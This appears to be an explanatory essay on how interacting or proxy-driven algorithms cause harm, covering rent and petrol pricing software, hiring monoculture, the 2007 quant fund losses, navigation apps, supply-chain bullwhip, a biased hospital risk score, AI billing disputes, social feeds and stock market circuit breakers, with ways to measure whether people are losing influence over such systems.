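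RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. Its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and it may train on such data only once the data are at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

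Cases against landlords went further in some respects. Greystar, one of the country's largest, agreed to pay several states $7 million and to stop using RealPage to set rents. A judge issued a final consent judgment for another landlord, LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). The Justice Department's July *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge would bar it from using other owners' confidential data, even to train its own software. North Carolina's separate case against RealPage was still active after the settlement.

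Cutting off confidential data would do nothing about the petrol stations, whose prices are public, and it might not deal with rivals who hand their decisions to the same outside company. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies this arrangement among large batteries that store electricity for the grid. The batteries' owners hire specialist firms whose algorithms decide how much power to offer at each price. When one algorithm bids for many batteries, holding back power from one can raise the price that the others receive. The study finds that 83% of this spillover goes to batteries with different owners. A regulator who counted owners would therefore see independent competitors even if a single provider made many of their decisions.

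### When everyone uses the same ranking

Sharing a system can also hurt the firms that use it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call the widespread use of one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), they modelled firms choosing whether to hire with a shared ranking algorithm or with their own less accurate judgment.

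In a small case of the same kind, two firms each have one job to fill, and the same three candidates apply to both, one strong and two equally weak. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and the other picks from the remaining two. Each firm's own reviewers rank the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A commercial program does better, ranking the strong candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

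If both firms use their own reviewers, the first to hire gets the strong candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm chooses the strong candidate if its own reviewers ranked that person first (60%) or second behind the weak candidate already hired (10%), for a total of 70%. The strong candidate therefore gets a job with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. If both firms use the program, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so the strong candidate gets a job only when the program ranks them in the top two, which happens 85% of the time.

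| Method | Firm A hires the strong candidate | Firm B hires the strong candidate | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| A uses the program, B its reviewers | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the program | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm A gains by buying the program, and firm B then does better by buying it too. Both end up worse off than when neither had it, even though the program is more accurate than their reviewers. A good enough program would avoid this. If it ranked the strong candidate first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, the last figure in the table would be 90% and both firms would be better off than at the start.

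Firms may not want their pricing algorithms to become less similar. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models firms that predict what each customer will pay. In the model, customers fare worse as the firms' predictions match more closely. When customers are very sensitive to price, a firm can gain by using less accurate predictions that agree more with its rival's.

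AI models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, their answers would match a third of the time on a question with three equally tempting wrong answers. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are most likely to build products on.

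### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suddenly lost large amounts of money. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold borrowed shares that the models rated as expensive, so they expected to be safe whichever way the market moved. The funds lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, even though the overall American market rose on both days.

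Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT investigated the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They could not see the funds' actual holdings, so they took a simple strategy from earlier academic research and ran it on that week's share prices. The strategy bought shares that had recently done poorly and sold those that had recently done well. The table shows its daily return, and the effect on $100 of investors' money in a fund that had borrowed enough to multiply each gain or loss by four.

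| Day | Return without extra borrowing | Value of $100 in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | $85 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | $75 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | $93 |

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere as the mortgage crisis began. Selling the shares they owned pushed those prices down, and buying back the shares they had borrowed and sold pushed those prices up. Every fund with similar positions lost money on both, and some cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved the same prices further.

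The episode was both a correlated failure and an interaction failure, and it did not require the funds to communicate. They had hired people with similar training, who used similar data and knew the same published research, and their models had picked many of the same shares. Each fund could believe that its portfolio was varied, because the risk came from other funds' holdings, which it could not see.

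The explanation is an inference from prices, but Friday's rebound supports it. If the losses had reflected bad news about the companies, prices probably would not have recovered so quickly. A fund that held its positions through Friday lost about 7% over the four days, while one that sold out on Thursday lost a quarter of its money and missed the recovery. Goldman Sachs and outside investors put $3 billion into one of the bank's funds after it lost roughly 30% in a week.

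### How large these harms are

Programs that learn from profit have no reason to price above the monopoly level, because they would lose too many customers, and Calvano and colleagues found that prices rarely got even that high. The two booksellers' rules on Amazon could raise a price to $23 million because neither rule was based on profit. The harm from overpricing is a transfer from customers to owners, plus the loss from purchases that people no longer make. It could add up to a great deal of money if it spread across many products, and it could force some tenants to move, but people who overpay for petrol by a few cents a litre can still buy it.

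Monoculture can be worse for the individuals it affects. If all lenders use the same scoring model, a creditworthy applicant it wrongly rejects may be unable to buy a home. Here too, the lending system keeps working for everyone else, which is partly why the problem can last.

The fund losses of 2007 came closest to a systemic failure, because they spread between firms within days and forced some of them to sell. But they stayed mostly within one group of funds and partly reversed by the end of the week. They could have spread much further if the funds had been larger, or if their lenders had been so short of money that the losses made the lenders fail too. How far the losses could spread depended on how much the funds had borrowed and from whom, which no model for picking shares takes into account.

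High prices are less dramatic but have no equivalent of that Friday rebound. As long as each station's program learns that price cuts lose money, nothing in the market pushes prices back down. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to conduct a census of petrol stations' pricing software, which would show how many stations have it and whether neighbours that look like competitors use the same software supplier.

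## Whether proxies do lasting damage in logistics and institutions

Economists could measure how pricing software affected petrol margins in Germany because the software leaves a record of prices. The whimper story predicts slower harm in places where the official figures look good, which could include roads, warehouses, hospitals and social media feeds. There, a bad proxy in one system can be hard to tell apart from a failure caused by many systems interacting.

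One way to test whether a system's target is causing harm is to replace it with a better one and see whether the harm stops. If the harm continues after every system has a better target, the cause is how the systems affect one another, and somebody has to change the links between them.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Navigation apps mostly look for each driver's quickest route, which is what the driver wants. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that when all drivers choose routes this way, opening a new road can make every journey take longer.

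Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, either through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on that road. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, because otherwise some could save time by switching. Each trip then takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

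The city now opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time. A driver who uses it travels on both narrow roads and avoids both wide ones. If the other drivers stay evenly split between the old routes, the times change like this as more people use the link:

| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by an old route | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 65 | 65 |
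| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The link is always quicker than the old routes, so everyone ends up using it and every trip takes 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching back alone, because an old route would take 85 minutes. All 4,000 drivers would save 15 minutes each if they agreed to ignore the link or if the city closed it.

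This is purely an interaction failure, because each driver's target and each app's advice are right. The paradox also occurs without software. In Seoul, traffic sped up after the city removed a major expressway, and closing 42nd Street in Manhattan for a day in 1990 reduced congestion. But the table suggests that apps could make the problem worse, because the link slightly shortens the average trip when only a few hundred drivers know about it, and an app that tells everyone removes that benefit.

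If the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic, as in this model, a new road can lengthen total travel time by at most a third. Here the increase is 23%. Delays on real roads rise much more steeply near gridlock, so this limit doesn't apply to a city at rush hour.

### Navigation apps on real streets

Drivers without good information also waste time. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) tracked students in Singapore and found that the typical student could have saved 4 minutes 40 seconds with a better choice, on journeys averaging about 29 minutes. Most of those who always used the same mode of transport also kept to one route. Apps could therefore help a lot, but the question is what happens when nearly everyone follows them.

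In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning rush-hour traffic in three Italian cities, using real trips from GPS records and routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers following the services' routes from 0 to 100%, while the rest took an imperfect version of the fastest route. As adoption grew, traffic spread out slightly at first and then concentrated on fewer roads.

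| City | Fall in the number of road segments used at full adoption | Carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | Lowest when 70–80% of drivers follow the app |
| Milan | 4–7% | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom, but Bing Maps and Mapbox do best at 60–70% |
| Rome | 10–14% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service. Four of the six services end up increasing emissions, by up to 9% |

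TomTom also offers a route that balances travel time against fuel use, which in effect tests a better target. Its benefit in Rome peaked at 70% adoption and then shrank, much as the other services' benefits did. The greener target helped somewhat, since this service was not one of the four that ended up increasing emissions, but drivers still crowded onto the same green roads.

The simulation used typical traffic for the time of day, so it could not show how apps respond to a jam as it forms. Live information might spread drivers out or send them all to the next jam. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) modeled the second possibility, in which app users keep switching between highways and congestion swings back and forth with them. They propose limiting how quickly drivers react, which is the loose coupling that Dulac and colleagues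 recommended for other systems.

Google tested a remedy in ten large American cities, as described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). On alternate days for six months, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments per city whenever another route took a similar time. This changed the advice for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all the roads that gained or lost traffic. The latter increase would save about six seconds on a half-hour trip.

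Both researchers work for Google, but the experiment's design is strong because it alternated days, which let them compare each city with itself. The result shows that advising each driver separately wastes some road space, although this experiment recovered only a small amount. A bolder change might recover more. Google could make such a correction permanent by altering one program, and people who don't use the app would benefit too. According to Arora and Kreidieh, no leading navigation product optimized routes for the whole system as of July 2026.

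### How steady sales become erratic orders

Supply chains have had a similar problem since long before machine learning. Small changes in what customers buy cause larger changes in what shops order, and still larger changes in what wholesalers order from factories. Managers at Procter & Gamble called this the bullwhip effect, because a flick of the wrist makes the far end of a whip swing widely.

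Suppose a shop sells about 100 litres of milk a day. Its program forecasts demand by averaging the last ten days' sales, and it keeps enough milk in stock or on order to cover four days. One day the shop sells 110 litres. The average rises by 1 litre, so the program raises its target stock by 4 and orders 114 litres, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to meet the higher target. Ten days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the program orders only 96. A 10% rise in one day's sales has produced one order 14% above normal and another 4% below.

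In general, let p be the number of past periods in the average and L the lead time, counted as the number of periods of demand that an order must cover. If the extra safety stock stays constant, each order equals

(1 + L/p) × (latest sales) − (L/p) × (sales that have just dropped out of the average).

If sales on different days are independent, the variances of the two terms add up. Variance is the usual measure of how much a number fluctuates. Dividing the variance of orders by the variance of sales gives

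(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 4 and p = 10, the formula gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so orders have more than twice the variance of sales. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) derives the formula and shows that it is exact when the safety stock is constant. If the program also re-estimates the safety stock from recent sales, orders fluctuate more, and the formula is only a lower bound.

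The effect compounds if each firm forecasts from the orders it receives. In Simchi-Levi's lecture *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, the lower bounds for successive firms multiply. He also gives a formula for firms that all receive the shop's own forecast. With L = 4 and p = 10 at every stage, the ratio of order variance to sales variance is:

| Firm | Each firm sees only the orders it receives | All firms see the shop's forecast |
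|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.20 | 9.32 |

In the worse case, the factory's orders swing about four and a half times as widely as the shop's sales, measured by standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Sharing data roughly halves the variance of the factory's orders but leaves it above that of the shop's sales. Averaging over 30 days instead of 10 would reduce the shop's ratio of order variance to sales variance from 2.12 to 1.30, but the program would take longer to respond to a real change in demand.

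Every firm here has the reasonable target of holding enough stock for the demand it expects. The harm is idle warehouses, wasted food, shortages, and factories that alternate between overtime and short weeks. The firms themselves bear most of this harm, so they have good reason to look for ways to stop it.

### Whether learning systems order more steadily

The best evidence from real business is favourable. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, human buyers used to receive recommendations from an algorithm and could ignore them. The company then tried a system that learns how suppliers behave and makes the final decision. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system ran out of stock less often than the buyers while holding less inventory. When Chinese cities went into lockdown during the pandemic, the human buyers panicked and over-ordered, which caused a bullwhip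 effect. The system detected that suppliers were behaving differently and reduced the bullwhip effect.

Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, so independent confirmation would be welcome. According to Columbia Business School, a later Alibaba system handles more than a million product-warehouse combinations on the company's Tmall platform. It works reliably partly because its designers built in the standard inventory rule instead of having the system learn everything from scratch.

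A large retailer can steady its own orders, but nobody controls a chain of separate firms. Researchers study such chains with the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill, and they can't talk to each other. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models. Without special training, a small model, Qwen-3 4B, had 77% lower costs than teams of students.

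The average didn't show how much orders varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the same game 30 times with identical customer demand, orders varied slightly at the retailer but widely at the factory, even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, which suggests that the model lacked a stable ordering policy.

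The researchers then tried two kinds of training and a spending cap:

| Version of the model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with total spending capped at twice customer demand | About 22% lower | About 45% lower |
| One shared model trained on all four roles | 952 | 1,353 |
| Four separate models, each trained on its own role's costs | Higher than untrained | Orders still extreme in some weeks |

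In the last row, making each part better at its own job made the whole chain worse, which is the general worry about narrow optimizers reproduced in a laboratory. Like the separate models, the best version of the shared model was trained by scoring each decision on that role's own later costs. The main difference seems to be that the shared model learned from all four positions. Better coordination therefore didn't require a new target, but it did require firms to pool their experience, which rivals might refuse to do.

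Using different kinds of learning programs may also help. *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025) reports simulations in which a mix of programs dampened the bullwhip effect in cases where identical ones made it worse. This fits the earlier findings about algorithmic monoculture.

Other experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that the models reproduce the bullwhip effect, but their orders vary much less than those of human players. In Amar's *MANGO Arena* (2026), the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand with three small models, compared with 6 to 7 times with a textbook rule. The models often ordered nothing for several periods and then a large batch, even though batching saved them no money. Amar used only three demand patterns, and repeating a game with the same pattern and model sometimes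 changed the result 17-fold, so these figures are very uncertain.

As with pricing, experiments on language models are weaker evidence about dedicated programs than Alibaba's experience is. On balance, learned ordering seems more likely to dampen the bullwhip effect than to worsen it when one company trains and tests it across the supply chain. It could do worse when separate firms each train on their own costs. In either case, simple spending limits catch many of the extreme orders.

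### A risk score that measured spending

American hospitals use prediction programs to choose patients for extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their appointments. One widely used program predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much help the patient needed, since sick people usually cost more. But suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One sees a specialist every month. The other can't get time off work, goes twice a year and costs half as much. The program gives the second patient a lower score, although that patient may need the nurse more.

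*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared patients' risk scores at one academic hospital with their medical records. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for a programme of extra help, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses. The algorithm used predicted health costs as a proxy for need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because they had less access to care. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for the programme, and removing the disparity would have raised that to 46.5%.

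The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of its accuracy at that task would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in using cost as a proxy for health. The researchers worked with the program's manufacturer to build a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, this version reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

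This case clearly passes the test for a bad proxy. No second system had to change, and researchers and one company corrected the score fairly quickly. But outsiders noticed the problem because they had both the scores and the health records, while the hospitals had been using the score without comparing the two. The size of the national harm is also uncertain. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one medical centre and warned that their findings might not apply elsewhere. A successful trial of a corrected score also doesn't show how many hospitals switched to it.

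### Billing programs against claim reviewers

A better target is harder to introduce when two systems are competing. American insurers generally pay hospitals more for treating sicker patients, and hospitals report how sick a patient was through billing codes, which are a proxy for illness. Hospitals now use software that listens to consultations, writes the notes and suggests codes. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* explains that such records can help hospitals assign codes that pay more. Insurers use AI to audit claims and issue denials, and patients and doctors can then use AI to write appeals.

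Neither side can easily stop, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a hospital and an insurer can each buy a program for $1 million that wins $3 million from the other. If only the hospital buys one, it gains $2 million and the insurer loses $3 million. If both buy one, the winnings cancel out and each loses $1 million. But if either side then gives up its program, it loses $3 million instead. A hospital would be in that position if it told its software to aim for perfectly accurate codes while the insurer's software kept looking for reasons not to pay.

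The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this pattern, although much of it comes from the insurers and hospitals themselves. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) describes a research brief by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers. The brief partly blames AI-assisted coding for higher spending on hospital stays. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports the association's estimate of more than $2 billion in additional claims. It also reports that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, while the hospital chain HCA expects about $400 million. According to Roy and S K, HCA's finance chief has described its AI tools as a response to growing denials and underpayment by insurers.

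Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replies that insurers themselves exaggerate illness. Private Medicare Advantage plans receive more public money for sicker members, and the association cites an official advisory commission's estimate that exaggerated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to them. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025) reports that by October 2025, UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana all faced lawsuits alleging that they had used algorithms to deny patients care without human oversight.

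The Peterson Health Technology Institute evaluates digital health products and represents neither providers nor insurers. TechTarget reports its finding that AI for billing is raising "coding intensity", the number and severity of the conditions that hospitals record, and so increasing spending. AI also makes it easier for doctors to ask insurers for approval and cheaper for insurers to process each request. But there is no good evidence that the average claim now costs less to handle, and the two sides may just be exchanging more paperwork. That would be an interaction failure, because both programs would hit their targets without making the system cheaper.

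Recorded illness can rise without exaggeration, because a program that processes a whole consultation may record a real condition that a tired doctor would have left out. To find out how often this happens, doctors with no stake in the payment would have to examine a random sample of patients and compare their findings with the recorded codes.

The estimated $2 billion is also small, at a little over 0.1 percent of the more than $1.5 trillion that Americans spend on hospital care each year. The Medicare Advantage figure suggests that the payment rules would encourage exaggeration no matter who did the coding. The greater harm may be to patients who give up after a wrongful denial, which no estimate of claims spending includes.

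Hospitals, insurers and researchers have all noticed this contest, but nobody has corrected it yet. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* acknowledges that AI could improve a process that already has high costs, wrongful denials and overworked staff. Participants in the Peterson Institute's work proposed changing the process instead of adding technology to it. For example, doctors could accept a somewhat lower payment to skip the insurer's advance review, so the two programs would conflict less often.

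### What feeds do to their users

Social media companies rank posts largely by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. Engagement is a proxy for what users value, and Smitha Milli and colleagues tested that proxy in a 2023 audit of Twitter. They showed users posts chosen by the platform's algorithm and the newest posts from accounts those users followed. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it had chosen, and said those posts made them feel worse about the other side.

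Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules change how people feel about opponents. For ten days before the 2024 American presidential election, they reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting users of X (formerly Twitter) so that some saw fewer of these posts and others saw more. Feelings about the other party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale, warmer with fewer such posts and colder with more. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running such experiments, adds that seeing more of these posts increased negative emotions.

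A larger trial gave a similar result. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarization, on 9,386 users. Three of the ten outcomes the researchers chose in advance changed significantly. Polarization fell, and there were also changes in the number of good experiences users reported and the time they spent active on the platform. The other seven outcomes, including mental health and support for political violence, did not change significantly.

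The best-known experiments found smaller effects. Around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some got a newest-first feed while the rest kept the usual ranking. The newest-first group spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. In another experiment, Facebook users saw about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and their attitudes did not change measurably either.

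These results can be reconciled because a newest-first feed changes many things at once, whereas the experiment on X altered only the hostile posts. On Facebook, the newest-first feed showed people less uncivil language but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have offset one another. Critics also noted that Meta had temporarily changed its normal ranking around the 2020 election to limit misinformation, so the comparison group may have had an unusually mild feed. The results suggest that removing hostile posts has a small effect on feelings over a few days or months, and that switching off the ranking altogether is a poor way to achieve it.

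A more important limitation for systemic risk is that each of these experiments changed the feeds of several thousand people at most, in a country where nearly everyone else's feed stayed the same. If engagement rewards angry posts, politicians and newspapers may learn to write angrily, and people who never use the platform will read what they write. An experiment on individual users cannot detect this effect, because the treatment and control groups live in the same political culture.

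The experiments settle part of Stuart Russell's claim about feeds and extreme views by showing that the content of a feed can change its users slightly. None of them shows that a ranking program has learned to change people in order to raise its score.

Companies can notice and correct some of this. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had once given each emoji reaction the weight of five likes. Facebook's own researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or abuse, and in September 2020 the company reduced the weight of an angry reaction to zero. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people liked or reposted things when they saw fewer hostile posts, so a company may lose little by showing fewer. But a company that tracks only likes and reposts would never discover that it should, because those numbers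 would not reveal the benefit.

### Telling inefficiency from a loss of influence

Most of these harms look like ordinary inefficiency. Drivers lose seconds or minutes, factories hold too much stock, and insurers and hospitals pay for programs that cancel each other out. The risk score did more serious harm to the patients it passed over, but people knew how to fix it once someone had checked. A loss of influence would be different, because people would know about a problem, want to correct it and find that they no longer could. A single study can't distinguish a stable cost from the early part of a growing one. That would take the same measurements every year for a decade or more:

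| Measurement | Ordinary inefficiency | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the system's score and an independent check of the real goal | Stays steady, or narrows after each correction | Widens while the score keeps improving |
| Time from the first credible report of a fault to a lasting fix | Steady or shorter | Longer, even for similar faults |
| Cost of doing without the system for a week | Steady | Rises as staff lose skills and spare capacity disappears |
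| Effect when the responsible people overrule the system | The outcome changes as they intended | The outcome changes less and less |

The independent check must come from a source the system can't affect, as interviews with police officers did for recorded crime in New York. For a health score, it could be blood tests from a random sample of patients. For claims, independent doctors could review a few hundred approvals and denials each year without knowing what either side's program had decided. Google's alternating-day comparison could be repeated every year to measure how navigation apps affect a city. For feeds, the most useful comparison would give whole regions a different ranking for several years, so that local politicians and newspapers had time to adapt.

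Companies can easily count how often people overrule a system, but the count is hard to interpret. If Alibaba's buyers overruled the ordering program less every year, they might have good reason to trust it, or they might have forgotten how to order. The company could test this by having people order a random selection of products by hand for a few weeks each year. If they did about as well as buyers had done before the program took over, the decline would reflect trust. If they did much worse each time, the company would be losing the ability to run its warehouses without the program, even if its stock figures were the best they had ever been.

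## Whether people can notice the harm and reverse it

A serious accident becomes a catastrophe when people can neither undo the damage nor stop it. Before a harm can be reversed, someone has to notice it. The people in charge then have to agree on its cause, have the power to change the programs responsible, and have another way to do the work those programs were doing. Stock exchanges meet these conditions unusually well.

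### Cancelled trades, halts and price bands

Exchanges can undo a trade by cancelling it, as they did with the most extreme trades of 6 May 2010. But the possibility of cancellation can deter buyers. Suppose a share that traded at $80 in the morning falls to $30 in a crash, and a trader buys it and sells futures to protect the expected profit. If the exchange later cancels the purchase, the trader still has the futures position and loses money on it as the market recovers. Traders who foresee this may delay buying when buyers are most needed.

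A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone after a large fall in prices. The United States introduced one in 1988, after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, described in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

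After the 2010 crash, regulators and exchanges added "limit up-limit down" price bands for individual shares. Exchanges refuse trades too far from the share's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band and an average of $100, for example, the share can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands should prevent one-cent trades like those in Accenture, so nobody has to cancel them.

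### When the safeguards got in the way

On 24 August 2015, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price, according to an SEC staff summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Price bands paused trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80% of such products had none. One financial adviser had set orders to sell after a 15% fall, but prices fell so fast that the orders went through about 30% down. His clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening.

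Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell. The safeguards then slowed the recovery. The exchange NYSE Arca limited how far a fund's price could rise when it reopened after a pause, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Suppose a fund worth $100 has fallen to $70, and each reopening can raise the price by at most 10%. It can reopen at $77, then $84.70, then about $93, and reach $100 on the fourth reopening. If each limited rise triggers another five-minute pause, the limit, which was meant to prevent extreme prices, keeps the fund underpriced for 15 minutes after it first reopens.

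The market-wide breaker never triggered because the index it depended on was out of date. S&P calculates the index mostly from prices on each share's home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its shares in the index. For the rest, the index still used the previous trading day's closing prices. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the shares held by SPY had fallen 8% at current prices. A correct index would have crossed the 7% threshold and triggered a 15-minute halt. The halt might not have helped, though, because it would have started at about 9:35 and blocked trading while prices recovered.

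### China's four-day circuit breaker

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. On 4 January, the breaker's first day in force, the index reached the 5% threshold, then reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, and the trading session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the breaker that day.

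*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show how a circuit breaker can cause the falls it is meant to contain. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares need to be able to sell if prices drop. As the market approaches the point at which it will close, they sell early to avoid being left with shares they can't sell, and their sales push the price closer to that point. Economists call this the "magnet effect". In the model, the breaker makes very large daily price ranges rarer but medium-sized ones more common. A regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often the market will reach it, because the breaker changes how people trade.

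The evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. The published version by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reports that real trading data support the model. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the Chinese halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two Chinese thresholds. Even without a magnet effect, the thresholds were a poor choice because they were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two American thresholds. An ordinary fluctuation after the first halt could therefore close the market.

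### March 2020 and after

The American breaker operated four times as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, each time at the 7% threshold.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without doing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the market never reached the 13% threshold. The group's members were the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was partly judging its members' work. Other research gives its conclusion some support. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility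 and trading costs rose just after the market reopened, but that the halts also brought in buyers for the worst-hit shares. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. The pandemic had made shares worth less, so these further falls don't mean the halts failed. A halt gives people time to find out whether a fall reflects news or a fault in the trading. On 6 November 2026, the main index of South Korea's exchange fell more than 8% within minutes of opening, after a sell-off in American technology shares. The exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes, its tenth use of a circuit breaker that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Soon after trading resumed,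 the exchange also restricted selling by computer programs, Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports.

### Harm that never triggers an alarm

A stock market circuit breaker compares today's prices with yesterday's, so the S&P 500 could fall 6% a day for ten days, losing 46% of its value, without triggering the American breaker. People would still notice because share prices are widely watched, but few people watch the goals that a proxy leaves out. Suppose a hospital's staff lose 0.1% of their ability to work without a scheduling program each week. A weekly check would not detect the change, but the loss would be about 5% after a year and 41% after ten. An alarm for slow harm needs a fixed baseline, such as how well the staff worked without the program five years ago.

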